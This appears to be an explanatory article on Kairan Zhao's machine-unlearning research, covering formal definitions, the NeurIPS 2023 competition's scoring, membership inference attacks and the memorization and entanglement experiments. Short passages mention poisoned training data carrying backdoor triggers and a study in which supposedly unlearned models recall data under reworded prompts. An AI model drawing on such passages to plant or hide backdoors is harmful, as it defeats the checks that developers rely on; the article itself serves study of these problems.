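# Kairan Zhao on why machine unlearning is hard and how to improve it

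## Kairan Zhao and the problem of removing data from a trained model

Kairan Zhao is a machine learning researcher at the University of Warwick who works on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. They began a PhD at Warwick in January 2023 under Peter Triantafillou, after a master's degree in control engineering at Xi'an Jiaotong University and a *diplôme d'ingénieur* at École Centrale de Lille. Zhao's personal web page, which has news up to March 2026, lists them as a PhD candidate.

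Most of Zhao's work is joint. They helped organise an unlearning competition at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences, and analyse its results. Their main paper is *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), written with Meghdad Kurmanji, George-Octavian Barbulescu, Eleni Triantafillou and Peter Triantafillou. It shows that some data is much harder to remove than other data, and proposes an algorithm, RUM, that uses this difference. A workshop paper from the same year, *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, addresses the amount of computation this approach requires. Zhao was also an invited speaker at *Machine Unlearning, Privacy, and AI Governance*, a tutorial for technologists and policy specialists at WACV 2026, a computer vision conference.

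Zhao has written little about AI safety beyond a statement of interests. They write that these interests "center on AI safety and trustworthy machine learning", particularly how memorization, generalization and representation in neural networks shape learning and unlearning. They take no position there on AI risk or regulation.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

The oldest reason for unlearning is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a "right to be forgotten", which a person may invoke after a company has already trained a model on their data. Other reasons are unrelated to privacy. Some training examples have wrong labels, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "chair", and make the model less accurate. Others are poisoned, meaning that an attacker designed them to make the trained model misbehave, perhaps only when a certain trigger appears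 in the input. Large generative models have added further reasons. *Unlearning Data at Scale*, a 2026 ICML tutorial, lists copyright and safety alongside privacy.

Deleting the offending file from the company's disks does none of these jobs. A neural network is a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, goes through the data in small batches, and shifts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Once trained, the model runs without the files. The effect of any one photograph is spread over a great many weights and mixed with the effects of the other data, because a shift early in training alters the effect of every later batch. Nobody can therefore simply subtract the photograph's effect. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the non-convexity of deep networks: the error, as a function of the weights, has no single valley with one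 lowest point, which makes the effect of particular examples hard to trace.

The sure way to remove data from a model is to delete the unwanted examples from the training set and retrain from scratch. Researchers treat the resulting model as the standard because it was not trained on those examples. But this requires a full training run for each deletion request or batch of requests. Dividing the data among several smaller models reduces the computation, since only the models that saw the deleted examples need retraining. In the worst case, though, even sophisticated versions of this method take about as much computation as retraining from scratch, and the combined model may perform worse. Most research has therefore gone into approximate unlearning, which uses little computation to change the existing model so that it resembles the retrained one, but without a guarantee that it does.

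### How far the methods meet legal needs

It is doubtful whether such approximations are good enough for a company with legal duties. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) searched the EU's AI Act for obligations that unlearning might help meet. They set aside GDPR deletion requests, which earlier work had covered at length, but noted that recent studies cast doubt on whether unlearning can ever fully satisfy them. They found six possible uses for unlearning in complying with the AI Act, all with open problems.

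Unlearning works worst on poisoned data. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against such data, but Marino and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly fail to undo its effects. Providers struggle to find the poisoned examples, which usually look like clean ones, so trying to remove the backdoor is likely to damage the rest of the model. Correcting wrong labels is easier because it requires no privacy guarantee, and the provider only has to bring accuracy up to an appropriate level. However, studies disagree on whether removing some of the mislabelled examples helps or makes things worse.

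The remaining uses of unlearning face limits in principle as well as in technique. Unlearning only removes the influence of data, so it cannot fix a bias caused by missing data. When the aim is to stop attackers from extracting confidential training data, forgetting some examples can leave neighbouring ones more exposed. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the result, is safer, but a firm that has only somebody else's finished weights cannot use it. For copyright, the three assume that unlearning cannot undo the violation of training on a work whose owner had opted out. It might stop the model from reproducing the work, but even full retraining does not guarantee that, because a model that never saw the protected pictures of Spiderman may still produce something very like them from the rest of its data. Similarly, a model retrained without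 dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, may still piece it together from the data that remains.

Kurmanji co-authored Zhao's 2024 paper and two of the methods described below, so this criticism comes from within the field, and the paper making it concludes that researchers should close the gaps rather than give up. Much of what the three say about generative models draws on Cooper and colleagues, who conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (a 2024 preprint, published in 2025) that unlearning is not a general-purpose solution for controlling what such models do. The announcement of *Beyond Algorithms*, a Vector Institute workshop held in Toronto in July 2026, still described a gap between unlearning researchers and regulators. A provider that relied on approximate unlearning alone to meet a legal duty would be taking a considerable risk.

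### What counts as forgetting

The full training data $D$ is split into a forget set $S$, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set $R$, whose influence should stay. The training procedure $A$ produces the original model $A(D)$ from the full data and the retrained model $A(R)$ from the retain set alone. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the original model, the forget set and the retain set, and returns a new model.

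The definition that Zhao and colleagues use comes from earlier work and has its roots in differential privacy. It has two parameters, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ (delta), both zero or larger. $U$ is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearner if, for every set $B$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(R) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, R) \in B] + \delta$$

and

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, R) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(R) \in B] + \delta.$$

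For any group $B$ of models, unlearning must produce a model in that group about as often as retraining does. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how far the two probabilities may differ in proportion, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.01, and retraining produces a model in $B$ 20% of the time, unlearning must do so between roughly 17% and 23% of the time. When both parameters are zero, the two procedures are statistically identical and the unlearning is exact. For neural networks, the only known exact methods involve some kind of retraining.

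The comparison uses probabilities because retraining can produce many different models. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same retain set end with somewhat different weights. A mismatch between one unlearned model and one retrained model may therefore mean nothing. Over many runs, unlearning has to produce the same distribution of models as retraining.

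Under this definition, a model can forget an example and still get it right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of simple shapes. (Its lead author, Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind, is one of the two senior authors of Zhao's paper, along with Zhao's supervisor.) The forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still identifies the two circles correctly, because the remaining data has plenty of circles, but it gets the star wrong because stars are rare. A properly unlearned model should do the same. Unlearning has to remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on those three shapes.

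Triantafillou and colleagues would prefer to call this task "untraining". They want to reserve "unlearning" for the more ambitious aim of removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only some examples of it. A deletion request calls for untraining, while removing a model's knowledge of weapons calls for unlearning in their sense. A method that does well at untraining may be no use for unlearning. In their terms, the definition in Zhao's 2024 paper describes untraining, although the paper, like most of the field, uses the word "unlearning".

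The retrained model may not be a workable standard in every case. Yu (2026) points out in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that researchers formulated this standard for models whose training batches all come from one distribution, but developers now often train a model in several distinct stages.

### How the approximate methods work

Zhao's 2024 paper tests methods that others had proposed. Nearly all of them briefly continue training the original model, but differ in what they train it to do.

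Fine-tune, the simplest method, trains the model further on the retain set alone. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they are no longer trained on. It doesn't act on the forget set directly, so how much the model forgets depends on how long and how intensively it is trained.

NegGrad reverses normal training by changing the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. It does nothing to protect the rest of the model, and in practice the model's accuracy falls sharply. NegGrad+ fixes this by training for low error on the retain set and high error on the forget set at the same time.

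SCRUB pursues the same two goals using a teacher model and a student model. The teacher is the original model, and the student starts as a copy of it. Training moves the student's outputs closer to the teacher's on the retain set and further from them on the forget set.

L1-sparse is Fine-tune with a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. The technique comes from pruning, which removes unneeded weights from a network. The hope is that a model with fewer nonzero weights can store less about particular examples.

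Influence unlearning involves almost no training. It uses influence functions, a statistical tool, to estimate how a model's weights would have differed without a given example in the training data, then adjusts the weights by that amount. The estimate can be rough for deep networks.

Random-label and SalUn (Saliency Unlearning) are the relabelling methods. Random-label gives each example in the forget set a random label and trains the model on these false labels so that it unlearns the original ones. For example, a cat might be relabelled "lorry". SalUn does the same but changes only the salient weights, those that matter most for the forget set.

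### Guessing who was in the training data

None of these methods gives useful values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for a deep network, so researchers have to test the results instead. They look for good forgetting, an accurate model, and a short running time, which trade off against one another. They measure accuracy on the retain set and on fresh test data, and they time the method. Forgetting is harder to measure. The crudest check is to compare the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set with the retrained model's.

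A more thorough check is the membership inference attack (MIA), a test from privacy research that uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on. Suppose an attacker tests a classifier of animal photographs on 100 photographs from the forget set and 100 similar ones that were not in its training data. The attacker guesses "trained on" whenever the model gives the correct animal a probability above 90%. Before unlearning, 90 of the forget-set photographs pass this threshold but only 30 of the others do, so the attacker is right 160 times out of 200. If unlearning has worked, about 30 in each group pass, and the attacker is right about 100 times out of 200, which is no better than chance.

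Suppose that the unlearning goes too far and the model gives the correct animal almost no chance on any of the 100 forgotten photographs. The attacker can then reverse the rule and guess "trained on" when the model's confidence in the correct animal is unusually low. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made the photograph famous. Any method that pushes the error on the forget set as high as possible runs this risk.

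A cleverer attack might succeed where another failed, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the data. This problem also affects newer systems and other kinds of test. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which a model could pass standard tests of forgetting but behave quite differently once the researchers reworded the questions and prompted it strategically.

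## How the NeurIPS 2023 competition measured forgetting

The NeurIPS 2023 competition's organisers ran many attacks on hundreds of models and scored each unlearning method by the most successful attack against it. This was a stricter test than running one attack on one model.

The competition used a plausible scenario in which a company has trained a model to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then ask it to delete their data. Entrants had to write an algorithm to remove those people's influence from the model without damaging its performance for everyone else. Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, hosted the competition from 11 September to 30 November 2023. It drew 1,338 people from 72 countries, who formed 1,121 teams and made 1,923 submissions.

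*NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Competition* (Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2023) lists Zhao as one of 14 organisers. Zhao writes in their CV that they built baseline methods and attack models with a common interface, and checked the submitted code. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Eleni Triantafillou is the first of its 15 authors and Zhao is the sixth.

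### The task

The photographs came from CASIA-SURF, a collection of face images, and each was labelled with one of ten age groups. The original model, a fairly small image network called ResNet-18, classified 96.43% of unseen photographs correctly. The forget set was about 2% of the training data. The organisers never split one person's photographs between the forget and retain sets, since a real deletion request would cover all of them. Nearly all the forgotten photographs belonged to the most common age group, so the competition tested one rather narrow kind of request.

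Entrants submitted code for the organisers to run, and never saw the photographs or the models. The organisers kept the attacks secret so that nobody could design a method to defeat those specific attacks. They also rejected any method that took more than roughly 20% of the time retraining takes. For the final ranking, they drew a new forget set in case entrants had fitted their methods to the first one.

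### From error rates to a score

*Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) sets out the organisers' scoring rules, which estimate $\varepsilon$ separately for each forgotten photograph. In the definition of unlearning, the parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how far unlearned and retrained models may differ.

The organisers trained 512 models from scratch without the forget set, and ran the entrant's method 512 times on the original model. They then ran all 1,024 models on one photograph from the forget set and recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group, rescaled so that the values would roughly follow a bell curve. If the method has worked, nobody can tell the unlearned models' values from the retrained models' values.

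In this setting, an attack is a rule for guessing which group a number came from. The simplest rules use one threshold, as in a basic membership inference attack. Others use two and assign any number between them to the group with the narrower spread. These two-threshold rules detect an unlearning method whose models all give similar answers to a photograph when the answers of retrained models vary.

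A rule can mistake a retrained model for an unlearned one (a false positive) or an unlearned model for a retrained one (a false negative). Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make it impossible for any rule to keep both error rates low, because the definition implies that

$$\mathrm{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR} \ge 1-\delta,$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and that the same holds with the two rates exchanged. Solving both inequalities for $\varepsilon$ gives the estimate

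$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

The organisers calculated this for every rule and kept the largest value, which belongs to the strongest attack. Suppose the strongest attack on one photograph has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, and $\delta$ is close to zero. The two logarithms are $\ln(0.9/0.2) \approx 1.50$ and $\ln(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.08$, so the estimate is the larger one, 2.08.

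Each photograph then earns points according to its estimate. The rules divide the possible values into bins of width 0.5, numbered from 1, and a photograph in bin $n$ earns $2/2^n$ points. An estimate below 0.5 earns one point, an estimate between 0.5 and 1 earns half a point, and each further bin halves the points again. The photograph in the example falls in the fifth bin, from 2.0 to 2.5, and earns 0.0625 points. (The formula printed in the 2024 paper, taken literally, numbers the bins from 0 and would double every score.)

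The average over the forget set is the method's forgetting quality, $F$. To get the final score, the organisers multiplied $F$ by the ratio of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set, and by the same ratio on the test set. A method that forgets by making the model much less accurate therefore scores badly.

The best scores were low. A perfect method would score about 1, but the fifth-placed team's final score was about 0.079, according to *Machine Unlearning*, the slides of a talk on the competition by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues. A score that low is possible only if most of the forgotten photographs had an estimated $\varepsilon$ above 1. About 40% of the leaderboard still beat the organisers' baseline, Fine-tune.

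### Erase, then repair

Most of the leading methods first damage the model to erase the forget set's influence, then repair it by training on the retain set. The winning team, fanchuan, pushed the model towards being equally confident in every age group when shown a forgotten photograph. It then alternated between training the model to produce less similar outputs for forgotten and retained photographs and training it normally on the retained ones. The runners-up, from Kookmin University, used the forget and retain sets to choose 30% of the weights in the network's convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. They reset these weights to random values and retrained the model, with the other convolutional weights learning at a tenth of the speed.

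Other entries used cruder methods. Seif Eddine Achour, who came third, added random noise to the convolutional weights. Sebastian Oleszko, who came fourth, reset the 99% of weights that were closest to zero. Both methods disrupt the whole model and then retrain it on the data to be kept, without using the forget set. The fifth-placed team swapped the rows and columns of the small grids of numbers that make up the convolutional layers, and combined the resulting models with others it had trained on substitute labels.

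How well a repair phase works depends on the erase phase it is paired with. When Triantafillou and colleagues attached Achour's repair phase to the erase phases of the top two entries, the Kookmin method improved slightly and fanchuan's got worse.

### Results

After the competition, the organisers tested seven of the top eight entries against six published methods: Fine-tune, NegGrad+, SCRUB, Random-label, SalUn and L1-sparse. They left out the fifth-placed entry because they could not reproduce it. Several entries beat the published methods on both forgetting quality and final score. Oleszko's had the best forgetting quality but also took the largest penalty for reduced accuracy, which is unsurprising because it reset 99% of the weights.

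Triantafillou and colleagues point out that entrants had an advantage in this comparison because they developed their methods to raise this score, whereas the published methods may have had other aims. The organisers reduced the advantage by tuning the published methods to the same score, typically trying three values for each of three settings. This was still much less effort than a thousand teams could put in over eleven weeks.

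The ranking was fairly robust. The most thorough version of the evaluation used 1,024 fresh models of each kind for every repetition. Versions that saved compute by reusing some of the models ranked the methods in the same order, except for the one that used the least compute, which starts every unlearning run from a single original model. The organisers had used this version on Kaggle. It scored fanchuan's method too low, perhaps because that method adds no random noise, so its results from one starting point may vary too little to match the spread of retrained models.

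Methods that worked well on faces did not always work well on other data. The organisers tried the methods on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and letters, first with unchanged settings and then with light tuning. Oleszko's method was by far the best with unchanged settings. Some other entries did worse than the published methods, and Random-label did notably well after light tuning. The organisers found no settings that worked well for fanchuan's method, which had won the competition. More extensive tuning might have found some, but a company that wanted to use the method would also have to search for them.

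The evaluation would also require a lot of computation. Twenty repetitions with 1,024 fresh models each mean retraining more than 20,000 models, when the purpose of approximate unlearning is to avoid retraining even one. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that this makes sense only if the result of a single evaluation holds for many later deletions, which is hard to assume given the FEMNIST results. The result also depends on the forget set. Some photographs had very high estimates of $\varepsilon$ under all twelve methods that the organisers compared, although the hardest photographs were largely different for the two methods with the best forgetting quality.

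### Why matching accuracy is not enough

Many papers rely on the crudest check of forgetting, the gap in forget-set accuracy between unlearned and retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues compared this gap with their own measure, $F$. Fine-tune did badly on both. Its models classified 93.6% of the forget-set photographs correctly, compared with 85.6% for retrained models. Several other methods had similar gaps to one another but very different values of $F$.

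An unlearned model can have the same average accuracy as a retrained model and still differ from it on individual examples in ways an attacker can exploit. Suppose the retrained model classifies 86 of 100 forgotten photographs correctly. An unlearned model that also gets 86 right has an accuracy gap of zero, but if its 14 mistakes are on different photographs, the two models disagree on 28 of them. Or it may get the same photographs right, but with 99% confidence where the retrained model has 60%.

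This evidence comes from one dataset and one forget set, with $F$ as the standard. Using $F$ seems reasonable when the aim is to match the retrained model, since it follows the formal definition much more closely than the accuracy gap does. The organisers acknowledge that the simpler measure may be good enough for other aims. Their finding is also relevant to Zhao's research, because the tug-of-war score in Zhao's 2024 paper combines accuracy gaps on the forget, retain and test sets.

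### Later benchmarks and metrics

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest independent test of the entries. It compared 18 methods, including the competition's top seven, on nine combinations of dataset and network, and tried 300 settings for each method. The second- and fifth-placed entries were the most reliable. Both were in the best group on all nine combinations for resisting a simple membership inference attack. For matching the retrained model's accuracy, the second-placed entry was in the best group on eight combinations and the fifth-placed on seven. The winner was in the best group on five combinations for resisting the attack and six for accuracy. Fine-tune did surprisingly well, with six for resisting the attack and eight for accuracy, and Cadet and colleagues consider it a reasonable baseline.

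Those rankings depend on accuracy gaps and a simple attack, so they are weaker evidence of forgetting than the competition score. Even for retrained models, which had never seen the forgotten images, the simple attack classed 10% of them as training data in all ten runs. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the top-ranked Kookmin method reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 38%, compared with 55% for the retrained model. Cadet and colleagues also tested the best methods with U-LiRA, a much stronger attack that builds a separate statistical test for each example, and the second- and fifth-placed entries withstood it.

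U-LiRA is also flawed, because a ruined model that guesses at random passes it. The test checks whether an unlearned model's outputs differ between forgotten examples and examples it never saw, and random guessing produces no such difference. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed KLoM (KL divergence of margins), which, like the competition score, compares unlearned models directly with retrained ones. For each example, KLoM measures the margin, or how strongly a model favours the correct class over the rest, in 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. It then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of margins, a standard measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. KLoM covers retained and unseen examples as well as forgotten ones, so it also detects damage elsewhere in the model.

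By this measure, the earlier methods that Georgiev and colleagues tested, including SCRUB, often did worse overall than leaving the model alone. One reason is that examples reach the retrained model's level at different times, so whenever training stops, the method has pushed some too far and others not far enough. *Ascent Fails to Forget*, a 2025 paper that also uses KLoM, describes the same problem with as few as ten randomly chosen examples, where plain gradient ascent, the technique behind NegGrad, worked only with the right learning rate and stopping point.

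*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) also estimates $\varepsilon$, but for the forget set as a whole. Its auditor trains a model on a random half of some candidate batches of data, unlearns that half, and then guesses from the result which batches the model was trained on. The more often it guesses right over many runs, the higher the lower bound it can place on $\varepsilon$. These bounds were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee. For methods without one, including fine-tuning on the retain set and gradient ascent, they often exceeded 50 or 60. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 allows the two probabilities in the definition to differ by a factor of more than $10^{21}$, which is effectively no guarantee. The auditor has the unusual advantage of access to the model's initial weights and the order of the training data, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues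 did not test the competition's entries. The high bounds still give strong reason to doubt Fine-tune's good results in *Deep Unlearn*.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of forgetting. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for making image-unlearning tests reproducible, compares unlearned and retrained models on their weights, outputs, accuracy and vulnerability to membership inference. *Learning with Unlearning* (November 2026) still uses the accuracy gap as its primary measure.

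## Why some data is harder to remove: entanglement and memorization

In the NeurIPS competition, some photographs were hard to remove whichever method the organisers tried. Zhao and colleagues looked for general causes of this difficulty. They argue that unlearning is harder when the model represents the forget and retain sets in similar ways, which they call entanglement, and when it has memorized the examples in the forget set. Their tables support the claim about memorization much better than the claim about entanglement.

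### The tug-of-war score

The tug-of-war score (ToW) combines forgetting and accuracy in one number:

$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta_S)\,(1-\Delta_R)\,(1-\Delta_T)$$

Here $\Delta_S$, $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_T$ are the absolute differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget, retain and test sets. An unlearned model that matches the retrained model's accuracy on all three sets scores 1, and a large gap on any one set lowers the score.

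Zhao and colleagues used SalUn, a relabelling method, to make a model unlearn 3,000 images it had barely memorized from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The unlearned model classified 81.3% of the forget set correctly, against 99.7% for the retrained model, a gap of 0.184. Both models classified nearly all of the retain set correctly. On the test set, the unlearned model scored 79.2% and the retrained model 84.3%, a gap of 0.051. ToW is therefore about 0.816 × 1 × 0.949, or 0.77. Most of the penalty comes from forgetting too much, since the retrained model still classifies nearly all of the forget set correctly.

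ToW is based on accuracy gaps, which the competition report had found to be a weak indicator of forgetting. One of the paper's two checks is ToW-MIA, which replaces forget-set accuracy with the result of a simple membership inference attack. The attacker trains a classifier to tell retained images from test images, then applies it to the forget set. The attack's score is the share of forgotten images it classifies as unseen, and the unlearned model's score should match the retrained model's. In the SalUn example, the attack classified 96% of the forgotten images as unseen when run on the unlearned model, but only 1% when run on the retrained model, so ToW-MIA is only 0.054. ToW and ToW-MIA follow similar trends for most methods but can differ widely for the relabelling methods.

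The other check counts how often the unlearned and retrained models assign an image to different classes. On CIFAR-10, disagreement rose from 4.3% for little-memorized forget sets to 12.2% for highly memorized ones with NegGrad+, and from 6.0% to 7.1% with Fine-tune. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for ToW, but the percentages cannot refer to the forget set alone. The original model classifies every highly memorized image correctly and the retrained model only 23% of them, so the two must disagree on about 77% of that forget set, yet the paper reports 7.3% disagreement between them. The count evidently includes many other images, so the percentages greatly understate disagreement on the forget set.

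### Entanglement

Before a network classifies an image, it converts the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the network treats as similar have embeddings close together. Zhao and colleagues expected that if the embeddings of the forget and retain sets were thoroughly mixed, erasing one set would damage the other. They measured the mixing with an entanglement score (ES):

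$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}(\phi_i-\mu_R)^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}(\phi_j-\mu_S)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_R-\mu)^2+(\mu_S-\mu)^2\right]}$$

The embedding of example $i$ is $\phi_i$, and the mean embeddings of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data are $\mu_R$, $\mu_S$ and $\mu$. The numerator measures how spread out the retain and forget sets each are, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are.

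Suppose each embedding is a single number and the retained examples are at 1 and 3. If the forgotten examples are at 9 and 11, each set has a variance of 1, the set means are 2 and 10, and the overall mean is 6. The score is (1 + 1)/16, or 0.125. If the forgotten examples are at 2 and 4 instead, the set means are 2 and 3, the overall mean is 2.5, and the score rises to 2/0.25, or 8. The score can mislead because it measures the separation between the sets only by their means. If the forgotten examples are at 0 and 10 and the retained ones are at 4 and 6, both sets have a mean of 5 and the score is infinite, although the two sets are not mixed at all.

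The formula doesn't give a way to build a forget set with a chosen score, so as a shortcut the team ranked the training images by how far each image's embedding was from the overall mean. The 3,000 farthest images became the low-ES forget set, and blocks of 3,000 nearer the centre became the medium and high ones. On CIFAR-10 the three sets had average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. The team then tuned each unlearning method for the best ToW on each set.

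They did this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and both ResNet-18 and the older VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In all four cases, every method they tested scored worse on the high-ES set than on the low-ES set. On CIFAR-10, Fine-tune's score fell only from 0.952 on the low-ES set to 0.908 on the high-ES set, while Random-label's fell from 0.767 to 0.443. On Tiny-ImageNet with VGG-16, Fine-tune fell from 0.936 to 0.677 and SalUn from 0.934 to 0.411.

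The paper suggests that relabelling harms neighbouring examples. Suppose a cat image in the forget set and another in the retain set have similar embeddings. Training the model to classify the first as a lorry will probably make it classify the second as a lorry too, which will lower accuracy on the retain set.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation poorly. SalUn's accuracy on the retain set rose from 91.4% at low ES to almost 100% at high ES. Its ToW fell because it forgot too much, leaving the model with 40.7% accuracy on the high-ES forget set, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model. Random-label's retain accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.9%, but most of its low score also came from forgetting too much. The explanation works better for Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, where SalUn's retain accuracy fell from almost 100% to 82.4%.

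The choice of score also affects the results. On CIFAR-10, the ToW-MIA scores of both relabelling methods improved as entanglement rose, from 0.339 to 0.597 for SalUn and from 0.171 to 0.557 for Random-label, while every other method's score got worse. The claim that entanglement hurts relabelling methods most is therefore hard to accept as a general finding.

### Memorization

To measure memorization, Zhao and colleagues used a score from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. For an example $i$ with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

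$$\mathrm{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the chance that a model trained on all the data classifies the example correctly. The second is the same chance for a model trained without that example. An ordinary photograph of a cat might score 0.01, because a model that has seen thousands of other cats can classify this one almost as well without training on it. A cat with the wrong label "lorry" might score 0.98, because a model will give that answer only if it has learned this image. Unusual but correctly labelled images also tend to score high. Feldman showed that when data contains many rare cases, a model has to memorize some of them to get close to the best possible accuracy.

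By definition, a model that has not memorized an example gives much the same answer on it whether or not the example was in the training data. The original model therefore already resembles one retrained without that example, and the unlearning method has little to change. On highly memorized examples the two models differ greatly, so the method has to make a large change without disturbing anything else.

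Zhao and colleagues scored every training image and formed three forget sets of 3,000 images each, from those with the lowest scores, the scores closest to 0.5, and the highest scores. They ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50. The table gives ToW for some of the methods and for the unmodified original model.

| | CIFAR-10, low | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, high |
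|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tune | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.594 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |
| Random-label | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 | 0.770 | 0.548 | 0.409 |

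Doing nothing works about as well as any unlearning method when the data is little memorized. For highly memorized data, doing nothing fails almost completely, and most methods also do much worse.

On CIFAR-10, unlike the other methods, the relabelling methods score best on highly memorized data. They reduce accuracy on the forget set more than other methods do, which helps when the retrained model also gets most of those images wrong and hurts when it gets nearly all of them right. The pattern is stronger in the ToW-MIA results, where SalUn's score rises from 0.054 to 0.963 as memorization increases.

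The paper describes this reverse trend as a general feature of relabelling methods, but it does not appear in the CIFAR-100 results, where SalUn's score falls from 0.964 to 0.538 and Random-label's from 0.770 to 0.409, as the other methods' scores also do. On the highly memorized CIFAR-100 set, SalUn forgot too little rather than too much, with 33.6% accuracy compared with the retrained model's 2.6%. It also harmed performance on the retain set. The evidence for the reverse trend therefore comes from only one dataset and one network.

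### Are these two separate causes?

Zhao and colleagues say that entanglement and memorization are distinct. On CIFAR-10, all three memorization groups have high entanglement scores, between about 14,700 and 32,800, and the most memorized group has the lowest. Each entanglement group also contains images with memorization scores from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the two scores measure different things, but it does not show that each has its own effect on how hard data is to unlearn.

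The more entangled groups may be harder to unlearn simply because the model has memorized more of them, a possibility the paper's authors do not discuss. In the paper's tables, average memorization rises across the entanglement groups from 0.084 to 0.134 to 0.390 on CIFAR-10 and, less steeply, from 0.159 to 0.317 on CIFAR-100.

Even before any unlearning, the original model's ToW on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.944 at low ES to 0.759 at high ES. This drop is an effect of memorization, since the retrained model correctly classifies 95.1% of the low-ES forget set but only 77.3% of the high-ES one. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set drops from 92.2% to 37.8%. Harm to retained neighbours can't explain the original model's lower score, because nobody has tried to erase anything from it.

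Comparing the two experiments also suggests that entanglement by itself does not make unlearning hard. The little-memorized CIFAR-10 group has an entanglement score of about 21,100, thirteen times that of the "high" entanglement group, but SCRUB scored 0.988 on it, higher than any method scored on the low-entanglement group.

Entanglement may still matter, but the first experiment does not isolate it. A better test would compare forget sets with equal memorization but different entanglement.

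### What counts as hard

While Zhao's team was at work, Fan, Liu and colleagues were looking for the hardest possible forget sets. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) describes an algorithm that finds them by unlearning a candidate set, checking which examples the model still classifies well, shifting the selection towards those, and repeating.

On Zhao's scale, the resulting sets look easy to unlearn. When Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the retrained model misclassified 5.3% of the forgotten images. When they removed their worst-case tenth, the retrained model misclassified none, which suggests the original model had memorized very little of it. In a dataset of celebrity faces with a known link between sex and blond hair, many of the selected images showed blond women, a common type that the model could easily learn from other examples.

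The two papers' findings differ less than their uses of the word "hard" suggest. Fan and colleagues call a set hard when the model still recognises it after unlearning, while Zhao's team calls it hard when the unlearned model ends up far from the retrained one. By the second definition, Fan and colleagues' results largely match those of Zhao's team. They averaged the gap between the unlearned and retrained models over four measures. When they switched from random to worst-case sets, the average gap grew for all four relabelling methods they tested (from 1.89 to 24.51 percentage points for SalUn) and shrank for the other five (from 2.00 to 1.37 for Fine-tune). This supports Zhao's finding that relabelling does badly on little-memorized CIFAR-10 images.

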